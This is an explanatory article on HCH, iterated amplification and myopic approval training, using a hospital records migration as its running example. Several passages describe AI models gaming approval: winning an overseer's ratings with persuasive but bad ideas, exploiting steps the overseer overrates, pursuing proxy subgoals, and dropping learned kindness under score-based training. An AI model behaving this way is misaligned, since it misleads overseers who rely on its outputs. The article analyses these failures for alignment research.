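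Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH somewhat differently. In Zhu's version, the copies can communicate directly and all read and write to a shared memory. Knowledge can then build up over time, which might help someone who knows no calculus work out how to build a rocket. In Ought's version, no one can alter existing material, so a copy who wants to change a document makes a new version and passes on a pointer to it.

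Ought's reason is that changes to shared material can affect people far away in the tree, which makes it unclear what each person should do to help. If one copy moved the date of the switch in a shared calendar, another might finish a training plan without noticing. Documents that never change avoid this problem and are easier to check afterwards, so they suit the hospital better.

Letting Hugh keep talking to the same copy can also defeat the time limit. The first Hugh could give the entire plan to one copy and return with eighty follow-up questions. That copy would then spend 20 hours on the plan, and nobody would have divided the work. With real workers, Ought solves this by having a different person answer each message, so that only the written notes carry over.

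Zhu noted that most people used "HCH" to mean weak HCH, while Christiano had come to mean strong HCH. Claims about what HCH can do depend on which version is meant. Weak HCH can in theory solve problems that take a computer exponential time, as *Weak HCH accesses EXP* sets out to prove, and strong HCH can solve any problem that a computer can.

### Making sure that the questions end

The tree ends only if some copies answer without help. Identical copies can differ in this way because they receive different questions. One suitable rule, which Richard Kennaway suggested in a comment on Christiano's post, is that Hugh may ask the machine only questions "smaller" than his own, by some measure that cannot keep shrinking forever. The budget is such a measure. A copy with a budget of 21 answers can pass on at most 20, so the budget shrinks at every level until it reaches 1.

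Kennaway still doubted that this would achieve much, because Hugh would only get the answer he could have reached alone, but faster. For the hospital, a tree that matched 21 hours of Hugh's thought in one hour would still be well worth having.

Without a rule of this kind, questions can depend on each other in a circle. One copy says that staff training should begin eight weeks before the switch. Another says that the switch should begin as soon as the eight weeks of training are over. If T is the week when training begins and S is the week of the switch, their answers are:

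T = S − 8
S = T + 8

The second equation only repeats the first, so more than one pair of dates satisfies both. Training could be in week 9 and the switch in week 17, or training in week 40 and the switch in week 48. If the plan starts in March, week 48 falls in the middle of winter, when the hospital is fullest. More consultation would not change either pair, because both are self-consistent.

Other circles have no sensible solution. Suppose one copy decides that the pharmacy should move first if the laboratory does not, and another decides that the laboratory should move first if the pharmacy does. Let p be the chance of a yes for the pharmacy and q the chance of a yes for the laboratory. Then p = 1 − q and q = p, so both must be ½. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a consistent set of answers, but the only one here is to answer each question yes or no at random.

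A consistent answer can also be harmful. The reader who raised the problem of multiple solutions with Christiano imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a similar answer as a virus. Christiano thought such an extreme case unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions directly. Still, he suggested asking only well-founded questions, whose chains of subquestions always end, if close scrutiny could not catch such failures.

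He also warned about a more tempting kind of circularity, in which Hugh finds a good plan, asks "What is the best plan?" again, and adopts the new answer if it seems better. This spreads whichever plan the copies find most convincing. In theory, the best plan would spread through the tree as soon as any copy found it, but a convincing plan may still be wrong.

A depth limit ends every circular chain of questions, but it doesn't make the answer good. The copy at the bottom has to guess a date, and all the copies above then fit their answers to that guess. Vaniver, a reader, suggested passing down the whole chain of questions so far, so that a copy could see when a question repeats. The copy could report the repeat, and Hugh could then settle both dates together using a fact from outside the circle, such as when winter begins.

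### Planning the hospital's move

Part of the hospital's tree might look like this, with one branch written out to the bottom:

```
What should the hospital do in each of the next twelve months to move its records?
├── Which records should move, and in what order?
├── How should the staff learn the new system?
├── When and how should the wards switch over?
│   ├── Should the wards switch on one day or in stages?
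│   │   ├── How many helpers does a ward need after it switches?
│   │   ├── How many helpers will the hospital have?
│   │   ├── In a staged switch, how many patients a day will cross between systems?
│   │   └── How often will a crossing cause a mistake in a patient's record?
│   ├── Which months should the switch avoid?
│   ├── What has to work before a ward may switch?
│   └── How long should the old system stay readable?
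└── What could harm patients during the move, and how can the hospital prevent it?
```

The four copies at the bottom of this branch give these answers:

- A ward needs 4 helpers for two weeks.
- The hospital will have 16 helpers.
- About 30 patients a day will move between wards on different systems, 20 of them between emergency, surgery and intensive care.
- About one crossing in 200 will cause a mistake, because staff will have to copy the details by hand.

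The copy above them combines the answers. Switching all twelve wards on one day would take 48 helpers, and the hospital has 16. That is enough to switch four wards at a time, in three stages of two weeks each. Both systems will be in use for the four weeks between the first stage and the third. At 30 crossings a day, the copy expects about four mistakes in that time. If emergency, surgery and intensive care switch together, only 10 crossings a day remain, and the expected number of mistakes falls to one or two. The copy therefore recommends three stages, with those three wards in the same stage.

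Another copy, one level up, receives this recommendation and three other answers. The switch should avoid December to February, which are months 10 to 12 of the plan. No ward should switch until its staff have finished training and a trial copy of its records matches the originals. The old system should stay readable until its licence runs out at the end of month 12. Since the switch takes six weeks and must end before month 10, the copy recommends starting in the middle of month 8.

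The first Hugh combines this with the answers about records, training and patient safety:

- **Months 1–2:** remove duplicate records and find every place where the hospital stores allergies.
- **Months 3–5:** copy the records to the new system and compare them with the originals.
- **Month 6 to the middle of month 8:** train the staff.
- **Middle of month 8 to the end of month 9:** switch the wards in three stages, with printed allergy lists on every ward.
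- **Months 10–12:** keep the old system readable and correct any records that turn out to be incomplete.

Combining answers from different branches takes care, because the copies in one branch cannot see what copies in the others have decided. The copy in charge of training might have chosen months 3 and 4, when the staff are less busy, without knowing that the staff would have nothing to practise on until month 8. Hugh can avoid this by asking about the switch first and including the date in his question about training. The tree then takes longer than an hour, since some copies have to wait for others.

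Copies at the bottom of the tree make most of the forecasts of consequences. Before any ward has switched, they estimate how many patients will cross between systems and how often this will cause mistakes, using Hugh's judgement and documents such as the hospital's log of patient transfers. The rest of the plan depends on these estimates. If one crossing in 20 caused a mistake, instead of one in 200, the recommended switch would produce about 14 mistakes, and Hugh might prefer to hire more helpers and switch all the wards on one day.

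More thought cannot always improve a forecast. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of the weight of Mars, which nobody can work out without the right measurements. If the machine lacks a fact it needs, the best answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment. Hugh could add a trial on one small ward in month 4 and count the mistakes.

After the trial, the hospital can put the original question to the tree again with a pointer to the new information. Ought suggests keeping the earlier work and redoing only the answers that depend on what has changed. If the trial changes one answer at the bottom, only that answer and the three above it may need redoing, which is 4 of the 85. The hospital uses the trial's result as evidence for the next plan rather than as a reward for the last one.

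### How small errors add up

A tree with many answers has many chances to go wrong. Suppose that the plan is right only if all 85 answers are right, that each is right 98% of the time, and that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes no other mistake more or less likely. The chance of a correct plan is then

0.98⁸⁵ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

This test is harsh because a small error in the number of helpers might not matter, and a copy may notice when an answer from below looks wrong. If the copies caught and corrected half of the wrong answers they received, the chance would rise to about 42%. But no one checks the first Hugh's answer, and as Ought points out, a mistake by the person at the top makes the overall answer wrong.

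Christiano's name for the general remedy is reliability amplification. Zhu describes it as combining agents that are right only some of the time, say 80%, into a group that is right as often as anyone wants. The simplest method is to have three copies answer each question and take the majority. A vote fails only if at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The probability that all 85 votes succeed is then (1 − 0.0012)⁸⁵ ≈ 90%. This takes 255 answers and about 64 hours of work, and it requires the three voters on each question to share one set of subquestions and their answers. If each voter asked four subquestions of its own, and three copies voted on each of those, the tree would need 5,655 answers.

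The method has a long history in engineering. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) analyses a component that John von Neumann introduced for circuits with unreliable parts. It takes three signals and outputs the majority. If the component itself fails at least one time in six, its output is always less reliable than its inputs.

Hugh is more reliable than that, but he still shouldn't count the votes. If a wrong answer reaches him with probability a, and he misreports the result of the vote with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

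(1 − ε)(3a² − 2a³) + ε(1 − 3a² + 2a³).

With both at 2%, this comes to 2.1%, slightly worse than not voting. A program can count votes almost perfectly when the answers are numbers or yes or no. When the answers are paragraphs, someone has to judge whether two of them agree, and that person can make mistakes.

Answers that agree can also be wrong. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, a 1987 report by McAllister, Sun and Vouk, distinguishes agreement from correctness in software where several versions of a program vote on the answer. Its model assumes that the versions are independent. Copies of one person are unlikely to be, since they have the same knowledge and habits. Exact copies given an identical question in identical circumstances would give the same answer, so a vote between them would add nothing.

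Suppose, more moderately, that half of Hugh's errors come from blind spots that all the copies share, and the other half are independent slips. Taking a majority vote of three copies then raises the chance of a correct plan to only 41%. More voters would hardly help, because the shared errors alone limit the chance to 0.99⁸⁵, or about 43%.

| Arrangement | Answers | Chance that everything is right |
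|---|---|---|
| One answer to each question | 85 | 18% |
| Votes of three, independent errors | 255 | 90% |
| Votes of five, independent errors | 425 | 99% |
| Votes of three, half of the errors shared | 255 | 41% |
| Votes of three, independent errors, but a copy counts the votes | 340 | 16% |

The designer can make the copies' errors more independent by varying how they work. *Implementing our considered judgment* recommends running checks in different ways to see whether the results match. One copy could estimate the rate of record mistakes from the hospital's log, while another uses a report from a hospital that has already switched. A third could look only for reasons why the estimate might be too low. The copies would still share Hugh's general outlook, but a gap in one document would no longer mislead them all.

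Another difficulty is that planning questions often have several good answers, so a vote may not produce a majority. Three sensible copies, for example, might each name a different ward to switch first. In Christiano's version of reliability amplification, the three discuss the question and each propose an answer. Each then votes for every proposal they find acceptable, and the proposal with the most votes wins. This can work if good proposals are easier to recognise than to agree on in advance, but it leaves the copies less time to think about their own answers.

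### Signs of a badly run tree

Many failures show up in the record of questions and answers before anyone acts on the plan. The easiest to find is a question that a copy has passed on unchanged or only slightly reworded. If "How should the staff learn the new system?" leads to "What is the best way to train the staff?", the copy has used part of the budget without making progress. A useful test of a split is whether answers to all the subquestions would settle the original question.

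The same question may also turn up in several branches. Vaniver noted that a tree for a mathematical proof might prove one intermediate result thousands of times. In the hospital plan, two copies might ask how many helpers there will be and receive the answers 16 and 20, leaving it with incompatible assumptions. Ought suggests saving each answer and reusing it wherever the question recurs. This avoids repeated work and keeps the branches consistent, but it spreads any mistake to every branch that uses the answer. The answers that are reused most therefore deserve the most checking.

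Lost context is harder to spot because every answer can look reasonable. A copy who sees only "How long should the old system stay readable?" might recommend closing it after a week to save money, without knowing that some records will still need correcting. Ought warns that a large tree could fail in this way even if nobody makes a visible mistake, since no one sees the whole tree. A copy who asks a question should therefore explain what the answer is for. Ought also proposes a command that turns the tree into a document, which copies can examine through pointers. But checking a large tree piece by piece may be as hard as solving the original problem that way.

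Copies can also pursue a subgoal for its own sake. In Zhu's example, a group wants to increase YouTube's revenue and decides to aim for more views. Another group, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the view count by counting every view three times. At the hospital, a copy might receive the question "How can we move the most records by month 5?" and recommend leaving the duplicates in, because they raise the total. That answers the question correctly, but the hospital wanted each patient's details to be complete and easy to find.

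Zhu accepts that such distortions would grow as instructions pass through many layers of delegation. As a defence, Christiano proposes that the people or assistants in the tree be cautious about whether they are really helping, and ask for clarification when unsure. In strong HCH, a copy could ask what the records are for. In weak HCH, the copy can only send that question back as its answer, and Hugh then has to use more of his budget to ask again properly.

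## Train a model to stand in for the people, and count the cost

Real people could work through a tree of 85 answers. But a tree with ten levels, in which everyone above the bottom asks ten subquestions, needs 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 answers. If each answer takes a day, that is about three million years of work. If all the copies on a level worked at the same time, the final answer would arrive in about ten days, but the bottom level alone would need a billion copies of the same expert.

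Christiano guessed that a tree of this size, with pointers, could take someone who had never learned calculus as far as general relativity. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. A real planner can't consult a billion copies of Hugh, so it can only approximate HCH with a trained model.

### Versions of HCH that someone could build

Christiano's original post defines two such approximations, one for each of two common kinds of machine learning:

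- **HCHᴾ** uses a predictor, P. It is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ** uses a reinforcement learner, A. It is the output that A gives when it tries to get the best evaluation from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ.

HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P would have to guess what the ideal tree would conclude after millions of years of work. Nobody has seen such a conclusion, so P has no examples to learn from. HCHᴾ only requires P to guess how one person will reply after reading some of P's own answers. A developer can give those answers to a real person, record the reply and use it to correct P. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than P would by predicting HCH directly, but HCHᴾ is easier to build.

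The two also differ when P is unsure what the person is like. Suppose P thinks Hugh is equally likely to allow six or eight weeks for staff training. In HCH, every copy is the same Hugh, so ten copies asked this question all say six or all say eight. If HCHᴾ draws each copy separately from P's beliefs, all ten agree only about once in 500 times. A good prediction of HCH would have to keep the copies consistent with each other throughout the tree. According to *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, Christiano was pessimistic about doing that but optimistic that a tree of separately drawn copies would be useful. People can probably work with slightly different versions of themselves, and the differences are small if the predictor knows the person well.

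Christiano drew the same distinction for max-HCHᴬ. A learner that maximised a score from the ideal tree would need that tree to produce it, whereas max-HCHᴬ needs only a person helped by the learner.

Every answer from HCHᴾ or max-HCHᴬ is an output of the predictor P or the learner A, so neither system can be more capable than the model inside it. Christiano suspected that max-HCHᴬ could make full use of its learner's abilities, but that HCHᴾ probably could not make full use of its predictor's.

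### The training loop

Neither definition explains how to get a good model in the first place. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a method called iterated amplification, which trains a model X with the help of a person H:

```
1. Start with an untrained model X, which answers at random.
2. Draw a question Q from the training questions.
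3. H asks a subquestion that would help with Q, and X answers it.
   Repeat this a fixed number of times.
4. H reads X's answers and writes an answer A to Q.
5. Train X to produce A when it receives Q.
6. Return to step 2 with the improved X.
```

Steps 3 and 4 are the amplification, since H and several copies of X together can answer more than X can alone. Step 5 is the distillation, which trains X to reach the same answer by itself.

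At first X's answers are useless, so H can answer only easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. At the hospital, X might learn how many helpers a ward needs after it switches. When H later decides whether the wards should switch on one day or in stages, X can supply the number of helpers and H only has to combine it with the other facts. After enough examples, X can answer the question about stages directly, and H can use that answer to help answer a larger question. The tree that X stands in for grows deeper, but H never handles more than a few answers at a time.

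The split doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from them. However, X may lose some of that gain when it learns to imitate the group. Suppose a single number measured ability, and in each round amplification added 10% and distillation then lost 3%. Ability would grow by a factor of 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067 per round and double in about eleven rounds. If distillation lost 10% instead, the factor would be 0.99 and X would slowly get worse.

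AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in a similar way. It searched ahead with the help of a neural network, then trained the network to match the results of the search. But AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Training on outcomes would mean waiting ten years for each new piece of data. H could instead ask X which neighbourhoods each design serves, how often the trains would break down and what construction would cost, and then decide how much each of these matters. The researchers hope X would learn H's values from such decisions while it learns about trains.

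The developer can discard the tree once training ends. By then, X may solve problems in a completely different way from H, perhaps by a shortcut that considers the whole problem at once. This can make X faster than any tree, but it leaves no record of questions and answers to check for a missed allergy list or a repeated question. The developer can recover some of that record by having a person split the question once more and ask X each part.

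### Imitation or approval

In this loop, X learns by imitation, as in HCHᴾ. The developer could instead have H, with X's help, rate X's answers and train X to earn high ratings, as in max-HCHᴬ. Hubinger compares the two:

| | Imitation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | An answer close to the one the person gives with the model's help | A high rating from the person, who has the model's help |
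| What unlimited training would produce | HCH, a tree made up entirely of people | A tree in which people alternate with models that seek their approval |
| Where ideas come from | The people in the tree | The models too, including ideas that no person would think of |
| How the answers may fail | They lack insights that people cannot reach by splitting a question | They contain ideas that are convincing but bad |

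The difference in what unlimited training would produce matters most for safety. The safety of HCH depends on how a large group of people would behave, while the safety of the approval tree also depends on the behavior of many different models, each trained to please a person who consults an older model. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, because any of the models might find ways to win approval without deserving it.

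He separates two questions about usefulness. One is whether a team ahead of its competitors could train this way without losing its lead. Training on approval may have the advantage, since people usually find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, and the model can learn more from each judgement. But a strong language model might measure the distance between two answers precisely enough to make imitation efficient too. He expects imitation to work well for decisions and other mental work, though not for fine control of a robot's hands.

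The other question is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Training on approval can produce better ideas or merely more persuasive ones. Developers will notice if a persuasive idea fails as soon as someone tries it, but Hubinger warns that if its faults take years to appear, training on approval may look much better than it is. The 45-year bridge is such a case, which is a reason to prefer imitation when the model has to write the plan itself.

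He also describes a way to make approval lead back to HCH. The person works out their own answer before seeing the model's, then rates the model's answer by how close it is to theirs. This removes the model's incentive to persuade the person, but also its chance to offer something the person would not have thought of.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2021

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles with known answers. Each gave X a collection of facts and then asked questions about them:

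- Given a rule for rearranging 64 items, where does an item end up after the rule has run up to 63 times?
- Given 64 definitions, some of which depend on others, what is the value of one variable?
- Given a function of six binary digits, what do its values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern?
- Given 64 points and 128 one-way links, how far is it from one point to another?
- Given 64 points in several separate groups, which label belongs to a point's group?

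The researchers wrote a program to take the person's place. For example, to find where an item ends up after 13 rearrangements, the program asked X where the item would be after 6, then where it would be after 6 more from there, and looked up the final step in the facts. The program split a question about 6 rearrangements into two questions about 3, which it could answer from the facts alone.

The researchers reduced the work further by training a second model, H′, to imitate how the program produced subquestions and combined answers. H′ then generated the training examples for X.

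For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on the correct answers. X learned all five tasks with at most a modest increase in training steps, although it never received the correct answers to the full questions. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed from 6,000 calls to the splitting program for the variables to 24,000 for the distances between points.

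Asking a circular question also helped in the distance task. To find the first step on the shortest route, the program asked X that same question, compared the answer with either a second answer from X or a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever seemed closer to the destination. Repeating this gradually improved X's answers, because the program could check the links and X was also learning to estimate distances. A planner that asks "What is the best plan?" again has no such check unless someone can reliably compare two plans.

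OpenAI, where the researchers worked, said it had not yet used a real person because that would add complications. The experiments therefore show that the training can be stable and reasonably efficient, but not that people can split real planning problems into smaller ones.

In June 2019 another group of researchers outlined three further projects: applying the method to high-school mathematics, training models on the inner steps of ordinary computer programs, and varying how much computation each question receives. They were not working on these projects at the time.

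In 2021, Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler and colleagues reported a larger test with real people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the entire book. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and compared the model's summaries to provide a signal for reinforcement learning, so the training combined imitation with approval. Because they worked on short pieces, they could give feedback without reading the whole book.

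The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020. People who had read the books rated its summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which is similar to the average rating for a summary written by a person, and about 15% received a 5. Many of its summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

This task was much more realistic than the five puzzles, and the model could handle books far longer than it could read at once. But a book is easy to divide because its text is already in order, so nobody had to decide which subquestions to ask. Deciding that is much of the work in making a plan.

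Some later work, such as *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING*, leaves out distillation. This approach needs no new demonstrations from people, but every new question requires another tree.

### What the stand-in costs

Training the model can take a lot of people's time. If a person had spent 15 minutes on each of the 24,000 calls in the distance task, the calls would have taken 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, because imitating how a person splits a messy question is harder than imitating a short program. The examples also have to be good, because if Hugh tends to forget the pharmacy, a model that imitates how he splits questions will too.

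Hubinger suggests that the model could stand in for the person some of the time, and more often when it is confident. If Hugh handled only one question in twenty, the 6,000 hours would fall to 300. But the model may be confident about a poor way of splitting a question, and then Hugh is unlikely to see the mistake.

Hugh also can't record all his examples in advance, because he reacts to X's answers, which change during training. A model of Hugh trained on his reactions to poor answers may not respond well to good ones, so Christiano and colleagues had to keep updating H′. To make the training target change more smoothly, they also took answers from an average of X's recent versions instead of always using the newest.

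The designer also has to choose the training questions, which must include every kind of subquestion that might come up as well as the questions people care about. A model trained only on questions such as "How should the hospital move its records?" would not be trained to estimate how many patients move between wards in a day. In the 2018 puzzles, the researchers could choose the right mixture because they knew all the possible subquestions. For a hospital, the designer would have to discover many of them during training.

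Mistakes can also build up from round to round. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was in turn slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. A simple model shows how serious this could become. Suppose every answer depends on two subanswers, and each round of distillation spoils a fraction δ of the answers. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the share of correct answers after n rounds is

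(1 − δ)^(2ⁿ − 1).

The exponent is the number of answers in a full tree with n levels and two subquestions per question. With δ at 0.5%, about 86% of answers are right after five rounds, but only 0.6% after ten. Distillation hides the tree inside one model, but a mistake anywhere in the tree can still spoil the result.

Results on the puzzles were much better than this because more training made errors rarer, and because the splitting program could report inconsistent answers from X instead of guessing. A developer can measure how often X reproduces the answers it was trained on, but in a real planning task may have no way to find out how often those answers were right.

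The price of using the system depends on how much of the tree remains. For the tree with ten levels and ten subquestions per question, the options are:

| Who answers | Work for each new question |
|---|---|
| People throughout | 1,111,111,111 days of work |
| A model throughout | 1,111,111,111 calls to the model |
| A person with ten copies of the trained model | 1 day of work and 10 calls |
| The trained model alone | 1 call |

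At a tenth of a cent per call, running the whole tree with a model would cost about $1.1 million per question. The last two options are far cheaper, but they work only if training succeeded, and training also costs money. In 2018 each training example required 3 to 10 calls to each of X and H′. X then learned from each example about ten times, so producing the examples roughly doubled the total computation per question. Christiano and colleagues saved much more than that by asking many questions about the same set of facts, which X had to process only once. This made training about ten times faster. A hospital that asks hundreds of questions about one set of documents could make the same saving.

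### Whether an imitation can keep learning

A model that imitates Hugh perfectly today may later fall behind him, because he will keep learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability. If someone explains a subject to one, it will usually remember nothing of it in the next conversation.

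Steven Byrnes, who also doubted Christiano's methods, has been arguing about this with the researcher Cole Wyeth since 2025. Wyeth and Abram Demski had proposed a scheme related to HCH in which a person takes advice from a slightly smarter model under strict rules. Another model learns to imitate the person and the adviser together, then takes the person's place, and the process repeats. Byrnes objected that the first round of imitation would lose the person's ability to work things out over weeks and months, and that later rounds could not restore it.

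Wyeth answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes replied that by the same reasoning a good enough imitation of AlphaZero should learn as AlphaZero does, and he suggested a test. Developers would train AlphaZero at chess to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. They would train a second network on the complete history of AlphaZero's improvement, freeze its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and see whether it could continue the improvement by itself to 3500, far above any human player. Byrnes was certain that it could not. Wyeth agreed about present methods, but thought a future imitation learner could if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

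Byrnes (2026) develops this argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. AlphaZero and the human brain improve by changing themselves over a very large number of steps, with later changes building on earlier ones. A frozen model would have to reproduce this process without changing its weights. An ideal imitation learner could search every possible program until it found AlphaZero's learning method, but real training searches only what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do with fixed weights. Byrnes concludes that, in practice, the only way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out. At that point, the developer is running the original learning method rather than imitating it.

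Byrnes illustrates the limit with a man called Joe. He thinks language models can imitate Joe both as he is today and after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics that their training data covers. But Byrnes doesn't think they can imitate how Joe learns in a way that would extend to years of work on a field nobody has yet invented.

Wyeth considered this an objection to current algorithms, not to imitation itself. He accepted that a model probably needs more than the text in front of it to learn, but he saw no reason in principle why training by imitation could not produce a system that updates its own weights as it works. He weakly expected fairly small changes to be enough, such as occasionally training a model further on its own reasoning.

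Byrnes allowed that if developers had a family of learning methods that included human learning, imitation could in principle pick out the one that matched Joe. He then asked why they would need Wyeth's chain of advisers when they could run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times normal speed. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, since no person has lived that long, and that copies of Joe might be much less capable than other AI systems of the time. Wyeth has since come to doubt his own plan for a different reason: it is hard to limit how much calculation an adviser has already done during training.

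Their disagreement affects safety as well as ability. Wyeth's case for imitation rests partly on the view that a pure imitator is probably safe. Byrnes pointed out that developers can no longer rely on that view if they add another kind of learning to make up for the imitator's limits. In his example, an agent learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it then keeps learning from the game's score. Wyeth said he wanted the system to learn only by imitation, using better methods.

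#### Notes and new evidence

Readers of Byrnes's post asked whether a model could get around the problem by writing notes to itself. One argued that a model could work out a new concept, write a clear explanation of it, and build on that explanation. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a model whose training data contains no linear algebra. Its developers give it several textbooks on the subject but do not change its weights. He predicts that it could not solve difficult new problems in the field. The model has to interpret all the text again each time it produces a word, so its own notes would be as hard to understand as the textbooks.

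The reader agreed that current models would fail this test but thought reinforcement learning might teach later models to write notes they could use. Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment. Another reader suggested that the real limit is the transformer, because it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each word. If so, a different kind of network might be able to imitate learning.

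The readers also discussed experiments in which one network trains on records of another network's learning. In one case, the imitator seemed to improve much faster than its teacher. Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably seen the teacher's later, better play, which was missing from the graph, and the reader who had cited it agreed that the graph could not settle the question. Someone who wins a video game quickly after watching a friend discover how to win has learned the winning method, but may not have learned how to discover one. A third reader reported a small success on a much simpler task, in which a network that had imitated a rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 turns kept learning correctly up to turn 100.

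Another option may be to change the model's weights directly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this kind of continual learning may be closer than people assume. In February 2026, the company Sakana published a method that trains a network to turn a document into a small change to a language model's weights. A reader mentioned the method to Byrnes, who did not count it as continual learning because, in his sense, a system must build new knowledge and not just absorb what it reads. The method might still help a hospital's planner remember the result of a trial.

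Imitation is easier in HCH than in Wyeth's plan because each copy works for only a short time. Byrnes himself grants that future models might match what people can learn in a minute. A model of Hugh has to reproduce only fifteen minutes of his work, during which he mostly uses what he already knows. Imitation becomes difficult again when a plan depends on ideas that are new to every copy. The copies would then have to develop those ideas through written notes. A tree of real people would face a version of the same problem if none of them had long enough to study the notes.

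The hospital could simply let the real Hugh do the learning. He can study the trial on the small ward in month 4 and then record new examples of how he would split and answer the questions it affects. The model is still trained only by imitation, but it can learn no faster than Hugh does, and each update takes more of his time.

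## Use the tree to approve a learner's steps

In the second design, a learner proposes the steps of a plan, and the tree judges each step before anyone knows how it will turn out. At the hospital, the learner might propose in month 4 that a program compare the pharmacy's allergy list with every patient record. Copies of Hugh then work out how useful this step would be for the rest of the move, and their numerical answer becomes part of the learner's reward.

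MONA then trains the learner to maximise rᴵ + rᴬ, the immediate reward plus this approval. Suppose the program's comparison takes staff time, for an immediate reward of −2, and the copies forecast that it is worth 10 to the rest of the move, for a total of 8. Hugh would have checked 500 records by hand, which has an immediate reward of −1 and an approval of 7, for a total of 6. Training therefore makes the learner more likely to propose the program.

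This takes only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. To train neural networks this way, Farquhar and colleagues collect complete runs, cut them into one-step episodes, and add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included. A standard algorithm then updates the learner on each episode as if nothing came after it. The overseer can also give a single number that covers both the reward and the approval.

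Because this training doesn't need the final result, it can prepare a learner for a job that happens only once. Without moving any real records, a designer could write hundreds of descriptions of a hospital halfway through moving its records, ask the learner for the next step in each, and submit the proposals to the tree for approval.

### Approving steps or writing the plan

A reader of the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked why the overseer shouldn't choose the actions itself. The reader expected a learner trained on approval to propose whatever the overseer would have chosen anyway, steps that look impressive but achieve nothing, or useful steps that the overseer would never have thought of. Training a learner would be justified only in the last case.

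One author answered that the experiments on programming and loans showed the last result. The true quality of the agent's work rose during training, although the agent and the overseer began as roughly the same model. This evidence is limited because some of the feedback, such as whether the code passed the tests, came from outside the overseer. In the programming task, the researchers had also told the agent to act as a bad programmer, so it started out weaker than its overseer. The author expected the same improvement from a capable model not yet trained heavily on code, but the team had not tried this.

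Training a learner also takes far more work than having the tree write the hospital's plan, which needs 85 answers once. Even if the tree uses only 21 answers to judge each proposal, 2,000 proposals need 42,000 answers, or 10,500 hours of work at 15 minutes per answer. A trained model would therefore have to give most of the approval, and if that model also learned by seeking approval, the result would resemble max-HCH. Once training ends, the learner can act without the tree. Letting the tree write the plan is simpler for one hospital, but a company that moves the records of fifty hospitals a year has more reason to train a learner.

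### How much a learner can gain from approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about what perfect approval could achieve. The first concerns ideal approval, which equals the expected value of the next state if a perfect planner took over from there:

rᴬ(sᵢ, a) = E[ V\*(sᵢ₊₁) ]

V\* is the value of a state under the best possible policy. With this approval, the learner maximises the immediate reward plus the best achievable future reward, which is how a perfect planner chooses, so MONA produces an optimal policy. The MONA paper calls this an existence proof that short-sighted training can still produce good planning if the overseer has enough foresight.

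No overseer is a perfect planner, so the other theorem starts from an expert who may make mistakes. Let π be the expert's policy, and let the approval equal the true expected value of the next state if the expert took over:

rᴬ(sᵢ, a) = E[ V_π(sᵢ₊₁) ]

Then V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s. The learner does at least as well as the expert, and so at least as well as a perfect imitation of the expert. If the expert takes over after the current step, the learner's step must be worth at least as much as the expert's, because otherwise the learner would have chosen the expert's step. The same comparison applies in every later state.

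With the earlier figures, Hugh would take step A, the check by hand, which is worth 6. If he correctly values step B, the program, at 8, the learner takes B and gains 2 over an imitation of Hugh. But the theorem requires the approval to be the *true* expected value, and a person can only estimate it. Suppose the program misses every patient whose name the pharmacy spells differently, so B is worth only 2. If Hugh still values it at 8, the learner takes B and does 4 worse than an imitation of Hugh, which would have taken A.

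A learner that considers many steps can find ideas that Hugh would have missed, but it will also tend to find steps that its overseer overrates. Suppose it can choose from 20 alternatives to A, each really worth 4 and each with an independent 5% chance of being overrated at 8. The chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 alternatives, it is over 99%. Whenever at least one is overrated, the learner chooses an overrated step and loses 2 compared with choosing A.

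If the overseer's value for each step is wrong by at most e, a bad choice loses at most 2e, because the overseer can overrate the bad step by e and underrate the good one by e. Over T steps, the learner does at most 2eT worse than an imitation of the expert. For twelve steps and errors of at most 1 point, the limit is 24 points.

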